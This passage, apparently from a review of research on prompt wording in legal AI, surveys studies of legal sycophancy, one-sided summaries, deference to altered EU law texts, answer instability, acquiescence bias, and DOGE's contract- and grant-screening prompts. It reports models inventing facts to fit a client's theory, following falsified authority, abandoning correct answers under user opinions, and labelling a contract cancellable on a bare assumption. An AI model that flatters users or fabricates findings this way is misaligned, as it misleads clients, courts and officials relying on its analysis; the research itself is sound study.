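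In the other case, parents complained about an online report with a photo. The client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photo was masked and where the report came from. Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps by treating the report as fabricated and the photo as identifiable. Both findings were invented, because nothing in the consultation established them. The error in the pay dispute was closer to overconfidence, because the client's theory was possible but the model had not checked it.

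Zhang and colleagues call both failures legal sycophancy, but the scores aren't enough to show that a wish to please the client caused them, because a model can also leave a fact unresolved when it doesn't know the law. A better control would have a neutral person or the opposing party describe the same dispute. The researchers also report 95.5% agreement in a human check of the graders on 422 items, but those items covered the questions the model asked and the legal issues it resolved, not fidelity or the handling of facts.

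The experiment ran each case four times with the same underlying facts but a different type of client: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients, who challenged the lawyer, had less effect. This suggests that missing information harmed the analysis more than pressure did.

### Summaries written for one side

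A prompt can also assign the model a side. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The control prompt was "Please summarize the judgment." Other prompts told the model that it was a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney or a lawyer for one party in a private dispute.

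The researchers used two other language models to list the facts and legal reasoning in each ruling and check which of these each summary included. Summaries for attorneys generally included fewer facts than those for a judge or with no stated role. How much of the legal reasoning the summaries included varied without a consistent pattern.

In criminal cases, o1's summaries for a defense attorney tended to leave out more facts than its summaries with no role, even though they were about twice as long (an average of 670 words versus 337). Part of the extra length probably came from the prompt, which told the model to find arguments for the client and to "anticipate and refute likely counterarguments". The judge's prompt asked for the facts and then the legal arguments. The experiment therefore changed the task along with the role, so it can't isolate the effect of the words "You are a defense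 attorney".

The researchers measured one-sidedness as the share of favorable facts that a summary included minus the share of unfavorable ones. A positive score means the summary favors the defense.

| Summary of a criminal case written for | Score with GPT-4o as grader | Score with DeepSeek's model as grader |
|---|---|---|
| No stated role | 4.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Judge | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |
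| Prosecutor | 0.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Defense attorney | 1.2 points | 4.1 points |

Summaries written in the defense attorney role favored the defense slightly more than those written in the prosecutor role, but slightly less than those written with no role. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs of the analysis. For example, the 1.2 points for the defense attorney have a standard deviation of 2.2. The counts are therefore little evidence that the models hid facts that hurt the client.

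Human readers saw a much clearer difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and judged whether each summary favored the defense in criminal cases or the plaintiff in private ones. They judged that all of the summaries o1 wrote for the defense favored the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote for a prosecutor. The slant may therefore come more from emphasis and argument than from the choice of facts. However, the sample is small, and the readers agreed with each other only moderately on criminal cases and less on private ones.

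Cho and colleagues measured what the summaries included and omitted, not whether they contained anything false, so an invented counterargument or precedent would not have affected the scores. The results are evidence that taking a side changes a summary, but they do not show how often models invent findings.

### Misleading authority in the text

The main experiment in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* used documents that misstate the law. Molfetta and colleagues built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union laws in which one law repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. Each model answered the questions separately with no text, with the real texts and with altered texts. When the prompt included real or altered texts, it warned that the texts might be incomplete or wrong and said the model could disregard them.

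One question concerned the fishing rules in force on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for fishing saithe, but an older one still governed herring. The altered version of the text extended the new regulation to all fishing voyages, added that it "replaces all temporary arrangements" and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. These changes made the wrong answer look right without stating it.

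The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions about EU law. Guessing would get 25%.

| Model | No text | Real text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

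Every model did much better with the real text than without it, and much worse with the altered text. Most models scored below chance on the altered text because the alterations pointed to a particular wrong answer.

Partly altered texts also lowered accuracy. The researchers divided the texts into chunks and altered between 20% and 100% of the chunks. GPT-OSS 20B had an accuracy of 53.9% with no text at all. Its accuracy was 35.7% with 20% of the chunks altered and fell steadily to 14.8% with all of them altered.

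Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less. The table doesn't support this well because size is confounded with model family, and only two families appear in more than one size. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on altered text than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models differed by 0.3 points, or about three questions. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 8B, which are the same size, differ by 11.5 points.

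The authors also use an index of citation sycophancy, in which a lower value means more deference to false authority. The index is 1 − (G − C)/(1 − C), where G is accuracy with the real text and C is accuracy with the altered text. This simplifies to (1 − G)/(1 − C), the error rate with the real text divided by the error rate with the altered text. A model can therefore get a worse value simply by making fewer errors with the real text.

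For GPT-OSS, the index is 13.4% (11.6/86.3) for the 20B model and 8.7% (7.5/86.6) for the 120B model. Their error rates with altered text are almost the same, so the larger model looks more sycophantic because it made fewer errors when given the correct law. A fairer reading is that its greater knowledge of EU law did not make it any less likely to follow a false text.

Llama-3.1 8B had the highest accuracy with altered text and the lowest with real text. It seems to have relied less on the text it received, whether real or altered. A firm that chose a model only for its resistance to false documents could end up with one that performs poorly with genuine ones.

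The comparison with medicine is also less clear than the paper suggests. Both GPT-OSS models did far better on altered medical texts than on altered legal ones, with over 50% correct on the medical texts. Gemini also did somewhat better in medicine, but the other four models did worse. The paper's graph of falling accuracy uses GPT-OSS 20B, so it shows a gap between law and medicine that most of the tested models don't share.

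It is also debatable whether following a false text should count as sycophancy. In contract review, the model is supposed to follow the document it receives. A careful lawyer who had only the altered fishing regulation would probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Such a finding is wrong about the law, but it is based on the text under review, so it isn't invented in the sense used here. Permission to doubt the text did not prevent these errors, and the experiment had no version without that permission, so we can't tell whether it helped at all. Checking the text against an official database would be a more direct safeguard.

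### How the user states an opinion

Users often tell a model what they think the answer is. Unlike a false premise, such an opinion is stated openly, and the model can easily disagree with it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 ways of stating an opinion on 14 open models. It asked about 42,600 short-answer general-knowledge questions, each without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with a wrong one.

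The wording that lowered accuracy the most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. But read literally, this prompt asks the model to repeat the opinion it was just given, so X is arguably the right reply, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may change the task. The next largest drop, 16 points, occurred when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field.

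An opinion influenced answers more when the user sounded sure of it, and less when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Accuracy varied by at most 2 points between users who claimed expertise in the subject, claimed it in another subject or said they had none. Saying that the answer was for a very important project also made little difference. If this applies to law, a lawyer who writes "I am sure this clause is void" may influence the answer more than one who mentions 20 years of experience and leaves the question open.

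Correct opinions helped more often than wrong ones did harm. Averaged over nine topics, a wrong opinion turned 19.5% of the models' right answers into wrong ones, while a correct opinion fixed 52.8% of their wrong answers. A rule against stating one's view would therefore make answers less accurate for users who are usually right. Leaving the opinion out makes more sense for a user who wants an independent check.

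The larger models in this study abandoned correct answers less often, which seems to contradict the claim in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. The improvement was strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and then leveled off. Both results may hold for their own tasks, since rejecting a stranger's opinion about a fact is different from rejecting what looks like an official document.

Some results suggest where legal questions might be vulnerable. Wrong opinions influenced the models most on the hardest questions, where the models had the least knowledge to counter them. They also influenced answers to questions that asked for a category. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models switched from a right to a wrong answer in 84% of the trials. "Snake", "viper" and "reptile" are all true of the animal, so grading may account for some of these errors. Lawyers often ask for a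 category too, such as whether an agreement is a lease or a license, and the answer can decide the case. None of the questions in the experiment concerned law, however, so extending these results to legal questions is plausible but untested.

### An instruction to be helpful

None of the legal experiments described here adds "be helpful" to an otherwise unchanged prompt. Cho and colleagues' attorney prompts are helpfulness instructions in the broad sense, because they ask the model to support a client, but they also assign a role and a list of steps. In *DLawBench*, the model has a client to help but never analyzes the same case without one.

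The closest experiment is in medicine. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving models permission to refuse illogical requests. Molfetta and colleagues cite medical research in which a tendency to cooperate led models to comply with dangerous or illogical requests. One proposed cause is preference training, which may reward agreement with the user.

The medical work is a reason to test permission to refuse in legal prompts, but it doesn't measure the effect of asking a model to be helpful. That effect can't be calculated from the effect of permitting refusal. The requests also differ. An illogical medical request may conflict with a stable fact that the model can already state, whereas "Help me get out of this contract" is a logical request, and whether it has a good answer depends on the contract and the governing law.

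Researchers could run a legal test by giving a model the same set of sound and defective clauses with a neutral question, with "be as helpful as possible" added to that question, and with a client's goal added instead. If only the client's goal raised the false-finding rate, the common advice to avoid telling a model to be helpful would be about the wrong words.

### When advocacy becomes invention

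One-sided answers are sometimes appropriate, because lawyers have a duty to argue for their clients. Cho and colleagues based their prompts on Swiss law, under which a defense attorney emphasizes the arguments for the accused, while a prosecutor must consider evidence on both sides. A model helping a defense attorney would therefore be doing the wrong task if it gave only a balanced summary.

Argument also requires some freedom from existing sources. *Large Legal Fictions* notes that lawyers may welcome an analogy that nobody has proposed before, but can't tolerate a misstatement of the law. The two are sometimes hard to distinguish. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) observes that many legal questions have more than one correct answer, so it can be difficult or impossible to tell whether a model's answer is a hallucination.

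The line is clearer for individual sentences than for a whole argument. Suppose that the client in the fictitious contract wants to leave tomorrow without paying. The file contains only the contract and an email in which the other party, a contractor, says that it has stopped work. A model drafts a letter to the contractor with these four sentences:

| Sentence in the letter | What it is |
|---|---|
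| "Your email says that you have stopped work." | A fact from the file |
| "A party that has stopped work should not insist on 30 days' notice." | An argument, perhaps a weak one |
| "You agreed by telephone to waive the notice period." | An invented fact, since the file mentions no call |
| "Courts do not enforce notice periods against small businesses." | Invented law, if no court or statute has laid down such a rule |

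The second sentence may fail in court, but it doesn't invent anything. The third and fourth sentences do, and neither the duty to argue for a client nor more cautious wording would excuse the invention.

The second sentence is ordinary advocacy in a letter to the contractor, but it becomes a different kind of error, an overconfident finding, in a memo that tells the client "You do not have to give notice". The client needs to know how likely the argument is to succeed and what the other side will say. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that safe advice has to separate what the client says from what is unknown and what the evidence supports.

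Whether an omission is acceptable also depends on the reader. The letter need not dwell on the money the client owes for finished work, but the memo must include it. Cho and colleagues warn that a summary written for one side may leave out opposing facts and still look balanced. A lawyer who asks a model for the client's best arguments can reduce this risk by asking separately for the facts and decisions that hurt the client.

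Researchers could measure the boundary by checking every statement of fact or law in a one-sided document, ignoring how persuasive the argument is. The attorney summaries of Swiss rulings would suit this test because each can be checked against a published judgment. The rebuttals would need the closest checking, since the prompt asked for them whether or not the judgment contained material for one.

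## Experiments that reword or repeat the same legal question

Suppose a model reports a problem in 40 of 100 sound clauses when the prompt says "List the problems", and in 30 when the prompt adds "or say there are none". The added words may have prevented ten false findings, but the count might also have fallen to 30 if the reviewer had rerun the first prompt or written "Set out the problems" instead. The drop can be attributed to the permission to report no problems only if it is larger than the change produced by a second run or a neutral paraphrase. Studies that repeat or reword the same question measure this variation, so they are the control for every experiment on permission, fault-finding and helpfulness instructions.

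Few of the legal experiments had such a control, though it can matter. In the privacy-policy study by Aryal and colleagues, moving the standing instructions into a system prompt raised GPT-5.2's precision by more than half as much as defining "contradiction" did. Chance could explain either increase.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models the same 500 questions 20 times each and counted how often the winning party changed. The questions came from decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented, so both sides had a serious case. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers later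 tested o1 on 50 of the questions.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 runs gave a different answer, so these percentages are higher than the chance that a second run will change the answer. If the runs split 19 to 1, two runs picked at random will differ 10% of the time. If they split 14 to 6, two runs will differ 44% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions on which only a few runs differed from the majority.

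A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. Either answer is overconfident if it names a winner without saying that the question is close.

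The three main models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three changed their answer on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability had been unrelated. A lawyer therefore can't tell from one model's behavior which questions another model will answer inconsistently. The models would probably answer routine questions more consistently than these, which had divided the judges. All four models are now well out of date.

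The experiment also shows why repeating a question can't replace asking more questions. Claude agreed with the court's decision 52.9% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of one percentage point, which would make this better than chance, but that margin is correct only if all 10,000 answers are independent. Claude gave the same answer in all 20 runs on almost 90% of the questions, so the margin should be about four points, and the result could easily be due to chance.

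### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature of the three main models to 0, which should make their answers as repeatable as possible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, and the probability of choosing a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If the only two candidates score 2.0 and 1.9, the model picks the higher one 52% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 0.1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so by convention the model always takes the token with the highest score.

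The scores can still vary slightly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, but 101 if it added the two 0.4s together first. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that providers may send identical requests to different servers or divide the calculation differently each time, but they can't check this because the models are proprietary.

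When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and that token affects everything the model writes after it. The prompt in this experiment asked for step-by-step reasoning, which gives this many chances to happen. Temperature alone doesn't predict stability. OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, yet o1 changed its answer on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4o did at temperature 0.

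### The case for asking a model what words mean

American judges often give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker of English would understand them. Hoffman and Arbel (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, argue that language models can help courts predict what a contract meant. They see this as a middle path that admits some context but avoids unguided and biased use of evidence. In their view, a model doesn't have to be perfect if it makes interpretation cheaper and more consistent than it is now.

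Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom offered another argument in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use a word because they train on an enormous range of everyday writing. When he asked whether the work was landscaping, ChatGPT suggested that it was and Google's Bard was more equivocal, but their answers did not decide the case.

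Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, put the trampoline question ten times each to GPT-4 and to Gemini 1.5, whose model line had replaced Bard. GPT-4 answered "yes" eight times and leaned towards "yes" twice. Gemini leaned towards "no" all ten times. A judge who used either model alone would have found its consistency reassuring, but the two models disagreed, so consistency across repetitions does not show that a model is right.

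Ten matching answers are also weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. A model that gives the opposite answer a quarter of the time will still give the same answer ten times in a row in about 6% of ten-run tests.

### Rewording a contract dispute

Hoffman and Arbel tested five contract disputes with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi used the same disputes but had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. According to *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), Choi found the models unreliable when the wording varied.

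Using many paraphrases helps reveal uncommon reversals. If 5% of paraphrases reverse the answer, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of including none, while a set of 2,000 will include about 100. But Choi's results cover only five disputes. The machine-written paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable responses to a different question.

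Purushothama and colleagues used more disputes and controlled the wording more tightly. They worded the same question nine ways for each of 138 short insurance scenarios and tested 15 models. An updated version of the study, *Prompting from the bench* (2026), reports how often the answer to each form differed from the majority answer across the nine. The table shows those counts as shares of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

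| Form of the question | Differed from the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
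| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

All nine forms of the question produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. Some of this variation reflects trouble with negation in questions such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which also confuse people and which few lawyers would put in a prompt. But even without the four forms that differed most often, the other five all produced the same judgment in only about a third of cases.

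GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms of the question in 125 of its 138 scenarios. It was also the only model tested that resembled a commercial chatbot. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond pretraining and instruction-following because they wanted to test the argument that training on a vast amount of text is enough.

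The scoring method may also exaggerate the effect of wording. Purushothama and colleagues took each model's judgment from the probabilities of its first token, without letting it reason. Outside law, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the variation between prompts fell substantially when a language model graded the answers, since rigid scoring can miss correct answers that are worded differently. Purushothama and colleagues did check their scoring against the written answers and considered the first-token method more reliable for their task.

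### Whether steady answers match people's

Three of the 15 models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Such a model would look perfectly stable in repeated runs but be useless. Purushothama and colleagues therefore also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same scenarios, about 30 people per scenario.

GPT-4 matched people's answers best when given the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who said "covered" (R² = 0.60). With a probability cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, it agreed with the majority on 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

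GPT-4 also made some errors with high confidence. In one example, an insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and an artist's bathtub full of paint had cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", but only 17% of the people did.

A study by Martínez, which Purushothama and colleagues discuss, found similar agreement in real cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track what ordinary people think at least as well as the courts. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. They disagree mainly about the standard a model should meet, since it can be better than a judge's intuition and still be too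 unreliable to settle a case.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, raises an objection that better agreement would not answer. They argue that a legitimate act of legal interpretation requires more than words on a page, and that supporters of language models have not plausibly explained what else is needed.

Newer models may be more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with fewer forms of the question. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still didn't match people's judgments well. If this holds for other current models, neutral rewording may now cause less variation in answers than the older studies suggest, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

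### Whether models lean towards "yes" or "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question states. If models did the same, "Is there a problem?" would produce false findings even without loaded wording such as "the problems". Braun (2025) tested whether they do in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral form with two named answers, a yes-or-no form, and forms asking whether the model agreed or disagreed.

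The German questions are the most relevant to contract review, because they are about whether a clause in a consumer contract is void. Human reviewers labeled 718 of the clauses as valid and 37 as potentially void. The table gives the false-finding rate, which here is the share of valid clauses that the model called void.

| Model | "How would you assess this clause?" (void or valid) | "Is the clause void?" | "Do you agree that the clause is void?" |
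|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.6% | 29.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.5% | 48.2% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% |

Asking "Is the clause void?" instead of the neutral question more than doubled GPT-4o's false findings but nearly eliminated those of Llama 3.1 8B. A law firm that chose its wording by testing only one of these models could therefore get more false findings from the other.

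Braun ran each prompt only once, at a temperature of 1, so the study doesn't measure variation between runs directly. Even in the worst case, where a model's answers for every clause were coin tosses, two runs of the same prompt would seldom differ by more than about 5 percentage points. GPT-4o's increase of 20 points is far larger than that, but Llama 3.3 70B's increase of 3 points could be due to chance.

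The change in wording seems to have affected how readily each model called a clause void more than how well it told void clauses from valid ones. With the direct question, GPT-4o found 19 of the 37 void clauses instead of 13, and Llama 3.1 8B found 4 instead of 26. Neither model's d′, which measures how well it separated the two kinds of clause, was above 0.6 with either wording, so both were only a little better than guessing.

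Braun's main conclusion is that, in English, the models lean towards "no" whatever the question. The yes-or-no form produced between 31% and 203% more negative answers than the neutral form. But one of the seven English tasks, recognizing clauses that cap a party's liability, accounts for at least 72% of the net increase in every model. For GPT-4o, negative answers to the other six tasks fell slightly.

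The neutral question in the liability task asked what the clause specified about liability and allowed only "Cap" or "Uncapped" as answers. A clause that sets no cap doesn't necessarily say that liability is uncapped, so neither answer may have fit. GPT-4o wrongly answered "Cap" for 603 of the 623 clauses without a cap. When asked whether the clause specified a cap, it wrongly answered "yes" for only 5 of those clauses, but it also missed the cap in 414 of the 623 clauses that had one.

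The results for "Do you disagree?" don't support a general lean towards "no" either. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this is a definition?" means that it is one. Llama 3.1 8B chose the equivalent answer 2,915 times under the neutral form, so a consistent model would have said "no" about that often, but Llama did so only 1,390 times. Braun reports a rise in "no" answers because the paper compares this figure with the 479 times the model answered, under the neutral form, that the text was not a definition.

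The study is good evidence that the form of a question can change the number of findings, but not that models generally prefer one word. Braun acknowledges testing only one prompt for each form. A reviewer can ask "Is this clause void?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is this clause valid?" If the model answers "yes" to both, the reviewer can't rely on either answer.

### How many documents a comparison needs

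Suppose a researcher tests two wordings on 50 sound documents each. The model reports a false finding in 30% of the documents with one wording and 20% with the other. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 points (10 ± 1.96 × 8.6). The wording with the lower rate could therefore prevent many false findings, make no difference or add some.

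The researcher needs many more documents to have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a statistically significant difference when the true difference is this size. The usual formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1², or about 290 documents for each wording.

Testing both wordings on the same documents can reduce the number of documents needed. Suppose the model reports a false finding in 18% of the documents with both wordings, in 12% with only the first and in 2% with only the second. The rates are still 30% for the first wording and 20% for the second, but about 108 documents are now enough, because differences between the documents no longer obscure the effect of the wording.

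Testing more documents reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove the accidental effects of a particular phrase, since every document gets the same phrase. If the false-finding rates of equally neutral paraphrases have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the gap between two single prompts has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even when the instruction under study has no effect and the researcher uses thousands of documents. Averaging over ten paraphrases of each prompt reduces that standard deviation to about 2 points. El Hamdani and colleagues had more than enough questions for their comparison, but they tested only one sentence giving permission to say "I don't know", so their results can't separate the effect of permission from the effect of that particular sentence.

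## Reports from government, courts and legal practice

Outside experiments, people seldom record the wording of their prompts, and nobody prepares correct answers to check the output against. A script that reviewed contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 is a partial exception, because reporters obtained its prompts and output.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, sent software engineer Sahil Lavingia to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He had no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to write some of the code. The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model with instructions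 to label it "munchable" if the VA could cancel it. The model gave more than 2,000 contracts that label.

A source gave the code and the list of flagged contracts to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. ProPublica showed them to experts in AI and government purchasing and published the prompts with the experts' comments. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints that analysis, including the prompts.

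The script gave the model each contract twice. In the first pass, the model extracted ten details, such as the vendor and the total value, and the prompt told it to write "Not found" for any missing detail. In the second pass, it decided whether the contract was munchable. The system prompt for both passes named kinds of contracts to cancel, even though the first pass only collected facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions like these can confuse a model.

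The table shows the main criteria in the second pass. The last column lists what the model had to decide for itself.

| Kind of contract | Label | What the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care | Not munchable | Which equipment is "critical" and which therapies have "proven efficacy" |
| Necessary consultants whose work staff can't take over | Not munchable | Which consultants are necessary |
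| Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Munchable | What counts as a layer |
| Work that employees could easily do | Munchable | Which employees the VA has |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | Munchable | What counts as DEI |
| Maintenance that seems too expensive | Flag as possibly overpriced | What a normal price is |

Two long lists followed, one of 17 kinds of audits and inspections to keep and the other of 23 kinds of "soft services" to cut. The second list included "healthcare technology management", which is what hospital professionals call looking after medical equipment. Another part of the prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment from cuts, so the same contract could match both instructions.

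The prompt also had three "clarifications based on past analysis errors", all of which told the model to flag more contracts. Lavingia said a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". ProPublica found no clarification about contracts the model had flagged by mistake. Changes like these lower the threshold for reporting a finding.

The prompt, however, asked the model to determine whether each contract was munchable and allowed the answer "not munchable", so it was not simply a request to find fault. The model could also answer "N/A" for changes to existing contracts. The published sections of the prompt offered no way to say that the text was insufficient to decide.

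That omission mattered because the script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, in both passes. The experts noted that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

Several things therefore went wrong at once, and no one has rerun the script with only one of them changed. The errors ProPublica describes still allow some guesses about their causes.

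| Output | Relevant instruction | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices is munchable | Cancel services several layers removed from care | Wording |
| Many audit and compliance contracts are "soft services" | Spare compliance audits | Weak model or overlapping lists |
| Maintenance of patient lifts is munchable | Spare maintenance of critical equipment | Missing information and no "cannot tell" option |
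| About 1,100 contracts are worth $34 million each | Write "Not found" if the value is missing | Outdated documents and misreading |
| Very few contracts concern DEI | Cancel DEI contracts | Missing text |

In the internet case, the model's stated reasons were that the service was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. The first reason applies the criterion as written, so a better model might have reached the same result. The second is overconfident, because the model had no information about the department's staff.

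The clearest example of an invented finding is a maintenance contract for patient lifts, the ceiling-mounted devices hospital staff use to move patients. The model wrote "not found" for every detail of the contract, then labeled it munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The prompt offered a way to abstain on the details but not on the label. One contract can't establish that the missing option caused the guess, especially as the two passes asked different questions. A "cannot tell" option might have sent the contract to a person, but it would not have supplied the missing information about what the contract was for.

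The model was allowed to write "Not found", but it still gave wrong contract values. It valued 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, but it also says that the script sometimes had an outdated version of a contract and that the model sometimes copied an irrelevant number from the page, which is a misreading rather than an invention. The repeated figure suggests a common source, perhaps a number in standard text, but ProPublica doesn't identify one. The script didn't need a model for this step, since accurate values were available in USASpending, a public database.

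Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. In a ProPublica interview, he said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He put the "munchable" contracts at the top of a list and passed it to VA employees, who corrected the values. He said no contract ended "without human review", and the VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times.

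Human review can catch false findings if the reviewers have time to read the contracts. VA employees told ProPublica that before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. An internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. It isn't known whether the reviews of Lavingia's list were equally hurried.

ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. This doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations, because the VA canceled nearly 600 contracts overall and could have chosen these for other reasons. No one can calculate the script's precision or false-finding rate either, because no one has checked all of the flagged contracts or a sample of the others.

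The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) reports that reporter Brandon Roberts blamed ambiguity in the prompt for giving the model room to make things up. The internet contracts fit that explanation, but the wrong contract values don't, because the request for the total value was fairly clear.

### A yes-or-no question about grants

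DOGE used a much shorter prompt on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. According to Fortune (2026), DOGE asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", give a brief explanation, and be under 120 characters in total.

The prompt allowed "No", so it also let the model report finding nothing. But "at all" set a very low threshold, since almost any project on race or women's history could count as related. The format also left little room to express doubt. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that Justin Fox, the DOGE employee who ran the prompt, testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Without a definition, many of the answers can't be checked. Even a "Yes" that fairly answers the vague question might be a poor reason to end a grant.

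The government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and the recipients sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled for them. She rejected the argument that ChatGPT, not the officials, had made the decisions, and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument".

### What the public asks

Both government prompts set detailed restrictions on the answer, which members of the public seem to do much less often. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, analyzed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people asked a free legal-aid tool in 2023. Frank Bold, a Czech group that includes a law firm and a legal advice center, ran the tool on GPT-4 and added passages from its own guidance to each question. Users got one answer per question and could not ask follow-up questions.

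Only 28.57% of the questions placed any requirement on the answer, such as a structure or a step-by-step explanation, and the rest were open-ended. Half of the questions were no longer than 117 characters, and some were a single word such as "rent" or "divorce". Only about 30% gave any facts about the user's situation, although 35% asked for advice on what to do.

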